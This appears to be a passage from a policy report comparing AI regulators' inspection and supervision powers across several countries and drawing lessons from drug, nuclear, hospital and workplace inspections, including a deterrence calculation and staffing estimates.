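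Other Korean regulators have stronger powers and have used them. In February 2025, the data protection authority analysed the chatbot app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found faults in how it handled personal data. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in Korea, and in April the authority announced that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without the users' consent. Officials could establish this without visiting DeepSeek because the app runs on users' phones. Shin, Cho and Park explain in *Competition Inspections in 25 Jurisdictions* that Korea's competition authority can also inspect premises at any time without notice.

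### China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public. Under Article 19, as translated by the legal database CYRILLA, authorities carry out "supervisory inspections". Providers must explain where their training data came from, how much they used, how they labelled it and how the algorithm works. They must also give "necessary technical, data, and other support and assistance".

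This short text potentially grants a broad power. It sets no notice period, does not require suspicion, and, unlike the EU's rules, does not make source code a last resort. "Necessary" technical support could mean a test account or the model's weights, and the wording gives a company little basis for arguing that it means only a test account.

Officials in China can enter premises under other laws. Rules that the Ministry of Public Security issued in 2018 let police enter the offices and server rooms of internet companies to check network security and copy relevant information. Police can also scan systems remotely if they first tell the company, or announce publicly, when and what they will scan.

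The most important power in practice applies before a service launches. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment, and its provider must file information about its algorithms (Library of Congress, 2023). The first draft of the measures would have required an assessment for every generative AI service offered to the public.

The Financial Times described these assessments in July 2024, based on interviews with people at Chinese AI companies. Officials from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, sent the models large batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects. An employee of one company said a team had come to its office and worked from a conference room. The company failed the assessment at first and spent months adjusting its model.

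A Chinese technical standard indicates roughly what score a model needs to pass. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors put a random 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should refuse.

This testing is much more direct than what most AI regulators do, and Chinese officials have used it on the country's leading developers. But the tests concentrate on political content, so they are poor evidence of how well inspection would work for discrimination or safety. The measures also exclude systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a hiring tool sold only to employers probably falls outside them.

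Officials in China have had more to check since September 2025, when providers had to start labeling AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. The Cyberspace Administration of China also runs enforcement campaigns against AI products that have already launched. In June 2025 it announced that the first stage of one campaign had dealt with more than 3,500 products, such as apps that removed clothes from photographs. It didn't say how many cases involved a visit, and officials could have found most such apps by searching an app store.

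### United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has the most useful powers over an AI hiring tool, because the tool processes applicants' personal data. The ICO can serve an "assessment notice", which may require a company to admit officials, show them documents and let them watch the system at work. The company normally doesn't have to comply until its time to appeal has run out. In urgent cases the ICO only has to allow seven days, and it can demand immediate access to business premises if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and explains the urgency.

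The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can ask a judge for a warrant. Officials with a warrant may operate and test equipment that processes personal data, which could include running a hiring tool on invented CVs. The judge must normally be satisfied that the company had seven days' notice and refused access, unless a warning would defeat the purpose of the visit.

The ICO's best-known search shows why the power to act immediately matters. On 19 March 2018, the commissioner announced that she was seeking a warrant to search Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy accused of misusing Facebook data. The High Court granted it four days later and officers entered the company's offices that evening, so the company had four days' warning. Two months later, parliament passed the law that lets the ICO demand immediate access.

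Consumer law gives trading standards officers powers to make test purchases and enter business premises. They must give at least two working days' notice of a routine visit, unless they reasonably suspect a breach or notice would defeat the purpose of the visit. These powers could help officers inspect an AI toy, but would be of little use for a product that only employers buy.

The Competition and Markets Authority can search premises under a warrant in competition cases. Since January 2025, it has also been able to require the most powerful technology companies to run a test that it specifies. It must first designate a company for a particular activity, and in October 2025 it designated Google for search, including the AI summaries that appear above the results. The company operates the system during the test, as it does under Ofcom's remote viewing power. Such a test could show whether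 Google's summaries favour its own services.

The UK's AI Security Institute has the most experience of testing advanced models, but it has no statutory power to demand access to them. The Information Commissioner's Office's audits of AI recruitment tools also depended on consent. So far, the UK bodies with the strongest powers have not been the ones that test AI most extensively.

### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, gives officials no right to enter premises or test a system. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then advise or guide the companies involved. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government measures, but the Act contains no penalty for those that don't.

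Japan's government has relied on requests. In January 2026, for example, it asked X to stop Grok from producing sexual images of people without their consent. A request can work if the company cares about its reputation in Japan, and publicity adds some pressure, but a request can't force a company to hand over an internal test report.

Japanese officials who need stronger powers have to use older laws. The data protection authority can demand reports and inspect offices, though in June 2023 it only warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive data without permission. The competition authority can carry out surprise inspections, and in November 2024 it inspected Amazon's Japanese subsidiary on suspicion that the company made sellers cut their prices in return for a prominent place on the site. That case concerned a ranking system, which suggests that the authority could also inspect an AI company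 this way, but only over a competition problem.

### United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law. It can demand documents, written answers and testimony from a company, and presumably source code too. If the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Its staff can't enter an office and search it.

The FTC has sent these demands to AI companies several times. In July 2023, newspapers reported that the FTC had asked OpenAI for details of how it trained and tested its models and dealt with false statements about people. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children. As with the European Commission's written requests, the company searches its own records for the answers.

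FTC staff can buy a product like anyone else. Many court orders that settle FTC cases also state that its staff may pose as consumers or suppliers to check that the company is complying. An AI company under such an order knows that any new customer might be a regulator, which may deter violations more than an occasional visit would.

US state laws on advanced AI are mainly about disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither law gives officials a right to enter a developer's premises or test its model. The New York department also examines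 banks, but the RAISE Act doesn't give it the same examination powers over AI developers.

In the US, federal testing of AI models before release is formally voluntary. Since August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements that let a Commerce Department centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their new models. Developers may have less choice in practice, because ARI (2026), an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, says the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, the US government has considerable power over leading developers without any inspection law. Developers that depend on the government's approval will probably show it whatever it asks to see, and they have no statute to cite if a request goes too far.

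The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan US federal bill published in draft in June 2026, would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group considered the proposal too weak on the dangers of advanced AI.

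In July, its supporters introduced the part on audits and transparency reports separately as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). OpenAI endorsed the plan for outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Another bill would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, 2026, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*).

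Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 US AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 lapses. Outside audits would significantly change the present system, though much would depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. Any power to enter premises unannounced would have to satisfy the constitutional rules on warrants.

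### Should leading developers have permanent supervisors?

Some researchers think the few companies at the forefront of AI should be supervised more like large banks, with the same officials following a company for years. They consider inspections the wrong model for these companies. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision as powers to gather information combined with discretion over how to respond. A supervisor can act even if a company hasn't broken a written rule.

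Bank supervisors work at several levels of intensity. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) distinguishes automated monitoring of routine requirements, continuous monitoring based on a bank's own risk reports and internal audits, and full examinations of the most serious problems. For an AI developer, software could check that incident reports arrive on time, supervisors could read internal safety tests as staff complete them, and a team could spend several weeks on one difficult question, such as whether a model can escape its test environment.

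The main argument for continuous supervision is that AI changes quickly. The Systemic Risk Centre says that examinations are poorly suited to a fast-changing field because they are rigid and take a lot of work. An AI developer may release several models in a year, so an annual inspection would miss most of them. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* adds that officials need deep knowledge of one company, which they can gain only by watching it for a long time. A supervisor who read the developer's test reports every week would notice if one stopped appearing, while a visiting inspector might never learn that it had existed.

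Supervision is also suited to risks that arise before a product goes on sale. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a law on advanced AI should cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. A supervisor responsible for the whole company wouldn't have to determine whether product rules cover an incident during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* treats stationing officials in the developer's office as only one possible feature of supervision. People often imagine supervision this way, on the model of the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants. Treating it as optional seems right for software, since a supervisor would probably learn more from an account on the developer's internal systems than from having a desk there. But some information is never recorded in a system, and engineers may tell a familiar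 official things that they wouldn't write down.

GovAI discusses three objections: that the burden of regulation will keep growing and distract from the worst risks, that sharing information will create security problems, and that supervisors will use their discretion arbitrarily. It concludes that none is strong enough to defeat the proposal. The security objection is the easiest to answer, because supervisors can do most of their work without a copy of the weights. The objection about arbitrary discretion is harder to answer. If ARI is right about how the federal government now treats new models, US developers already face officials with wide discretion and no published criteria. A supervision law could improve on that by requiring supervisors to give reasons and allowing developers to appeal, though each safeguard would slow supervisors down.

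Bank supervision can fail even when supervisors have good access. After several US banks failed in 2023, a congressional hearing was titled "A Failure of Supervision" (Tarullo 2026). The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks. Its supervisors had spotted many of the problems but didn't make the bank fix them in time. AI supervisors could fail in the same way, especially if they came to sympathise with the company or hoped to work there. Moving supervisors between companies would reduce that risk, but they would lose some of the knowledge the system is meant to build.

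*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes leaving most oversight to private certifiers, which the government would authorise and supervise. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Certifiers could pay engineers more than a government agency can, but they might compete to be lenient, and a developer confident of winning its lawsuits could stay out.

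Lawfare describes growing support for a third approach, an industry-funded body under federal supervision, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers. Google proposed one in June 2026. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he wanted it working by the end of the year, and Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary had helped draft a similar plan. FINRA can demand and inspect its members' records because brokers agree to this when they join. An AI version could get similar access by agreement if developers had to join to sell their models.

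Anthropic prefers government testing modeled on aviation safety, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The institute criticizes OpenAI's rival plan for giving far more detail on overriding state laws than on how to measure risks or who would assess them. Those gaps would be a problem for any of these inspection systems, because a regulator with full access still needs to know which test results should stop a release.

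## How are other products inspected, and does surprise find more?

Inspectors of medicines, medical devices, nuclear material and chemical weapons can all arrive with little or no warning. Legislators and diplomats designed these systems for factories and laboratories, so only parts of them suit software. Researchers have studied surprise visits in some older fields of inspection, but not yet in AI.

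### Four inspection systems

| | Medicines in the US | Medical devices in the EU | Nuclear material | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Notified bodies | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
| Trigger | A new drug, a risk ranking or a specific concern | At random, at least every five years | Routine checks, or doubts about a state's declarations | Another member state's accusation |
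| Notice | Usually none in the US; usually weeks or months abroad | None | Usually 24 hours, sometimes two | 12 hours before inspectors reach the country |
| Access | Factories, laboratories and records | Manufacturers and, where appropriate, suppliers; samples for testing | Declared sites and, in many states, other places | Any site, but the state may shield unrelated secrets |
| Penalty for refusal | Regulatory action, such as blocking imports | Loss of the certificate needed to sell | A report to the UN Security Council | Loss of treaty rights; referral to the UN |

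The FDA picks factories for routine visits from a list of more than 4,000, ranked by risk, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced visits to foreign factories producing food, medicines and other medical products. It also planned to clarify that its inspectors should refuse hotels and transport arranged by the companies. The agency made more unannounced drug inspections in China and India in fiscal year 2026 than in the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

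The EU tightened its rules on medical devices after French officials discovered in 2010 that Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The company's notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law at the time of those visits had not generally required TÜV Rheinland to make surprise visits. The medical devices regulation of 2017 now requires surprise visits for all but the lowest-risk devices, and auditors must test samples.

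Many AI tools that read medical scans count as medical devices, so their makers can already receive an unannounced audit. For other AI systems that need a notified body, the AI Act provides for periodic audits but doesn't say that any must be unannounced. Recruitment tools have no notified body to audit them.

The IAEA checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its standard agreements mostly cover what a state has declared. In 1997, after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors, the agency adopted an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors access to other places in states that accept it. Inspectors must give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting. A speech published by the Carnegie Endowment (2004) welcomed the protocol but warned that no inspection system can guarantee that there are no small research efforts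 or facilities.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of another. The inspected state must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their landing. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, as long as it tries to answer the accusation in other ways. No state appears to have used the procedure since the convention took effect in 1997. The accuser has to make a serious public allegation against another government, and the organisation's executive council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote.

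### What carries over to software?

Under the device and drug rules, a company that refuses an inspection can lose the right to sell. This penalty would suit AI, because a large developer might accept a fine for refusing as a business expense but could hardly accept losing the European market.

Some of the chemical weapons rules could also help an AI company protect its secrets. A state can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to inspect instead of seeing all of them. Similarly, an AI company could let officials choose a random tenth of its logs. The rules also let a state log off its computers, but that would leave an AI inspector with almost nothing to see.

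Physical evidence is much harder to remove than software settings. In 2003 Iran delayed IAEA sampling at the Kalaye Electric workshop for months while it renovated the building, but swabs still picked up particles of enriched uranium. An employer can remove an age filter from a hiring tool in minutes, and unless a log or backup recorded the change, an inspector who arrives the next day will find no trace of it. An AI regulator therefore has more reason than the IAEA to worry about giving two hours' notice.

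AI regulators can test a hosted model from anywhere, whereas drug regulators have to buy pills and send them to a laboratory. About 90% of US prescriptions are for generic drugs, but the FDA has tested only a sample of drugs from time to time, according to *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns* (Roy, 2026). The agency announced a larger testing programme in November 2026, after reporters found that it didn't regularly test generics that doctors had warned about, or drugs from factories with serious violations. A factory inspection can miss a bad batch, just as a visit to an AI company can miss a fault that a few hundred queries would reveal.

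### Surprise visits to Indian drug factories

The most dramatic evidence that surprise inspections find more comes from India. In 2013 the head of the FDA's India office, Altaf Lal, learned that factories were using advance notice of inspections to falsify records. According to Eban (2019), hotel staff passed on inspectors' itineraries, and executives from different companies shared them in a WhatsApp group. Lal persuaded the agency to try visits with short notice or none.

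The first visit was to a factory owned by Ranbaxy, a large maker of generic drugs. The FDA had planned it for a Monday in January 2014, but the organiser feared a leak and sent the inspectors on Sunday. They found dozens of workers backdating training, cleaning and laboratory records, and a notebook listing the documents still to forge. At another factory, inspectors found perfect paperwork for sterility tests on samples that didn't exist. One inspector told Eban that a weekend's notice would give companies time to "put up a building".

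During the pilot, the share of inspections that led to the FDA's most serious finding rose by almost 60%. That figure probably overstates the effect of surprise. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press FDA Over Inadequate Inspection of Drug Manufacturing* notes that the FDA chose sites it already believed had significant problems. Such sites would have produced more serious findings even with notice.

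The choice of sites can easily have an effect that large. In the 2019 fiscal year, 13% of FDA drug inspections led to the most serious finding. In 2021, when the pandemic had stopped most routine visits and inspectors concentrated on urgent cases, the share was 30%, according to GAO, though the number of serious findings didn't rise. The forged records at Ranbaxy are therefore better evidence than the 60% figure, because inspectors could see how workers were using their last day of notice.

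The FDA ended the pilot in July 2015 without giving a reason. The House Energy and Commerce Committee later said the agency had considered the pilot an obstacle to closer cooperation with India.

A second pilot, which began in March 2022, has a better design. The FDA planned about 250 visits with at most 72 hours' notice and about 250 with at least eight weeks' notice across India and China, and would compare the two groups' findings and costs. By May 2024, it had started 110 unannounced visits and 32 announced ones.

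Even 500 visits may be too few to show whether surprise finds more. About 11% of FDA inspections in India lead to the most serious finding, according to an industry association quoted by Business Standard. If surprise raised that to 17.6%, an increase of 60%, comparing 250 unannounced visits with 250 announced ones would have a slightly better than even chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The FDA also announced its 2025 expansion before the pilot was due to finish. If nearly all visits become unannounced, the agency will have few announced visits to compare them with.

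### Hospitals and nursing homes

The best-designed study found no benefit from surprise. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial in which 23 Danish public hospitals agreed to take part. The researchers gave every hospital a date for a meeting with inspectors and let it assume that the inspection would take place in the two days before. Inspectors visited eleven hospitals on those days and the other twelve about three months early, without warning.

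Teams of a doctor and a nurse checked 113 indicators in each department they visited, including how staff identified patients and gave out medicines. They made 16,202 usable assessments. Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0% of assessments during unannounced visits and 96.5% during announced ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was about 0.6 percentage points, well within what chance could produce.

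The trial was large enough to rule out the five-percentage-point difference the researchers had expected, but not a smaller one. The 95% confidence interval allows for unannounced visits finding up to 2.5 percentage points more non-compliance. Since announced visits found only 3.5%, that would be an increase of about 70%.

The hospitals also had little reason to cheat. Ehlers and colleagues had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect any hospital's accreditation. Many Danish doctors already considered inspections a waste of time, so managers who expected a visit may not have prepared for it. If so, the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals. The result is good evidence that surprise adds little when nothing is at stake, but only weak evidence of how much it would add when a company faces a fine of €15 million.

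The inspectors reported no trouble finding the right staff or data on unannounced visits, which weakens the objection that surprise visits waste time because key people are away. The right people may be harder to find at a small AI company than at a hospital with several nurses on every ward.

In *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (2013), Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben found only three relevant earlier articles. They then compared the two methods in Dutch nursing homes, which inspectors visited first without notice and later by appointment. The surprise visits didn't reveal more risks or different ones, but they gave inspectors a better idea of the care residents received. Announced visits worked better for assessing how a home was organised.

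The order of the visits makes this study hard to interpret. Homes could fix faults after the first visit, which would have made the surprise visits look more productive. But inspectors on the second visit knew where to look, which would have had the opposite effect. An Australian review commissioned in 2017, *Short Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods Literature review*, still found too little evidence to say which method worked better.

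Inspectors who arrive unannounced may still not see normal behaviour. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during a week of unannounced inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Patients admitted during inspection weeks had significantly lower mortality, particularly in major teaching hospitals, according to the conclusion quoted in Credentialing Resource Center's *Heard this week* (2017). Staff apparently took more care once they knew inspectors were in the building. Inspectors of AI systems should therefore ask for logs from before the visit as well as watching the system run.

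### Workplaces and air pollution

Inspections can also improve a company's behaviour, whether or not inspectors find much. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that safety inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs. The researchers found no loss of sales, jobs or wages.

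US workplace inspectors normally arrive without notice, and the comparison group had no random inspection. The study therefore suggests that unannounced inspection is better than none, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from surprise. An announced visit might also have persuaded a factory to put guards on its machines.

Air monitoring shows more clearly what companies and officials do when they know when they will be monitored. Many US monitors measured fine particles only one day in six, on a schedule published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to measure the air around those monitors every day. The air was about 1.6% dirtier on average on unmonitored days. Cities also issued more pollution warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped time the reductions.

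The difference is small, and polluters could create it without breaking any rule on a particular day. Zou could detect it only because the satellites didn't follow the monitors' schedule. An AI regulator can similarly use an anonymous account to collect answers on days when the company isn't expecting a test.

### Why do the results differ?

Surprise matters most when a company can hide a breach quickly and has a strong reason to. Indian drug factories could forge a missing cleaning record over a weekend, and a bad inspection could shut them out of the American market. The Danish hospitals lost nothing by failing, and ward staff would find it hard to adopt good habits for just two days. Pollution falls in between, since a plant can cut its output for a day but loses money when it does.

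By this reasoning, surprise should help an AI inspector most in checking filters, instructions and staff messages, and least in checking a model's trained abilities. The stakes under the AI Act are much closer to those of a drug factory than to those of the Danish trial. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction on AI companies, and the studies differ in so many other ways that it remains an educated guess.

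The inspector's skill may matter as much as whether the visit is announced. A congressional committee analysed FDA inspections in India and China from 2014 to 2024 and found that some inspectors reported problems on all or almost all of their visits, while two never reported any, according to Medical Dialogues. Some of this difference could reflect the factories they visited. But an inspector who can't recognise a forged record will miss it even on a surprise visit, and an official who can't read an AI system's logs will miss the evidence in them.

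### How many companies must inspectors visit?

A simple calculation shows what surprise is worth as a deterrent. Suppose a company cares only about money. It will obey a rule if the fine it expects for breaking it is greater than the saving:

p × d × F > S

Here *p* is the chance of an inspection, *d* the chance that an inspection detects the breach, *F* the fine and *S* the saving. Therefore *p* has to be higher than *S* / (*d* × *F*).

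Suppose a hiring-tool provider would save €1 million by skipping its bias tests, and the fine is €15 million, the fixed maximum for most breaches of the AI Act. If inspectors detect 80% of breaches on unannounced visits, they need to visit just over 1 / (0.8 × 15), or 8.3%, of providers for the expected fine to exceed the savings. If notice lets companies hide so much that detection falls to 20%, inspectors need to visit just over 33%.

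| Detection rate | Fine | Share of companies to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | €15 million | 8.3% |
| 75% | €15 million | 8.9% |
| 20% | €15 million | 33% |
| 80% | €2.25 million | 56% |
| 20% | €2.25 million | More than 100%, so fines can't deter |

Surprise is very valuable only if notice makes detection much less likely. If notice lowers the detection rate only from 80% to 75%, inspectors can announce their visits and make a few more to compensate. In India, the FDA sends two inspectors on unannounced visits for safety, whereas it used to send one on most inspections. Doubling the staff this way would still be worthwhile if surprise made detection four times as likely.

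The size of the fine matters just as much, and regulators rarely impose the maximum. The Commission fined the fragrance company IFF about 15% of the maximum for deleted messages. The same share of a €15 million maximum would be €2.25 million. With a fine that size, inspectors would have to visit more than half of all providers, even with good detection.

Small companies are particularly hard to deter with fines. The AI Act caps their fines at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000, so if breaking the rules saved it €1 million, it would still gain even if it were sure to be fined. An order to withdraw the product might outweigh that saving.

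The model leaves out a good deal:

- **Other losses.** Companies also fear lawsuits, lost customers and orders to stop selling, all of which strengthen the deterrent.
- **Other ways of getting caught.** A former employee or a journalist may expose the breach without any inspection.
- **Mistaken findings.** If inspectors wrongly fine 5% of the honest companies they visit, honesty pays less. The rates of 8.3% and 33% rise to 8.9% and 44%.
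- **Time.** A fine in three years' time worries a start-up less than this month's costs, and the saving may grow every year until somebody notices.
- **Ignorance.** A provider that doesn't know its tool is biased can't weigh the saving against the fine. An inspection can still help by telling the provider about the fault.
- **Targeting.** Inspectors who choose companies by risk can make fewer visits, unless companies learn which signs of risk to hide.

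Data from the drug industry fit the idea that frequency matters. RAPS reports that research led by the economist Emily Cuddy on FDA inspections from 2012 to 2022 found that foreign factories complied less well the longer they had gone without a visit. The FDA made 1,065 drug inspections in the 2023 fiscal year and had about 4,700 factories on its list a few months later, so it could visit at most 22% of them in a year. In the example above, that rate would be more than enough if the visits were unannounced, but too low if factories had notice.

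### Staff, laboratories and money

A regulator can meet an inspection rate only if it has enough inspectors. Suppose a country has 1,000 providers of high-risk AI systems and each inspection takes two officials six weeks, including preparation, testing and writing up. If each official works 46 weeks a year, an annual inspection rate of 8.3% needs about 22 officials and a rate of 33% needs about 87.

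Inspectors are hard to keep. The FDA's main group of drug inspectors has about 230 positions. Between October 2021 and June 2024 it hired 105 people and lost 105, according to GAO. The FDA blames travel, pay, poor training, workload and the effect on family life. New inspectors also need experience before they can work abroad. An AI regulator would need less travel but would have to compete with developers for the same engineers.

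A new inspection policy may change little without enough staff to carry it out. The FDA announced plans for more surprise inspections abroad, including at food factories. Six months later, inspections of foreign food factories had fallen to their lowest level since 2011, excluding the pandemic, according to *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts* (Waldman and Roberts, 2025). About two dozen current and former FDA officials blamed staff cuts.

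The AI Office has about 140 staff, which is few for its tasks. Lawfare calls it significantly under-resourced and cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Office must also supervise AI systems, and the national authorities that can inspect on its behalf may be short of experts too. The AI Act requires member states to give their authorities enough money and enough permanent staff who understand AI, but doesn't set a number.

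Laboratories are less of an obstacle to inspecting AI than to inspecting drugs or cars, because officials can test a hosted system cheaply with ordinary computers and a paid account. Costs rise when they have to run large models themselves or pay people to read thousands of answers. The Act requires the Commission to designate testing centres that can advise national authorities, so each country doesn't have to build its own. *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance and compliance of products*, an opinion from the European Economic and Social Committee, asks for "adequate, predictable" funding for authorities and for future rules that take account of AI.

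If the AI Office finds a breach, it can reclaim costs from the company, including staff and technical resources, under Article 75a(1) in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The EU budget still has to cover inspections that find nothing, as well as training and equipment. An office that relied heavily on recovered costs would also have a financial reason to find breaches.

Makers of medical devices pay their auditors, called notified bodies, whatever the result of the audit. This gives the auditors a steadier income, but they depend on customers who can switch to another auditor. Charging every large AI developer a yearly fee, payable to the regulator, would avoid both problems. The FDA already collects yearly fees from makers of generic drugs, although the money hasn't solved its staffing problems.
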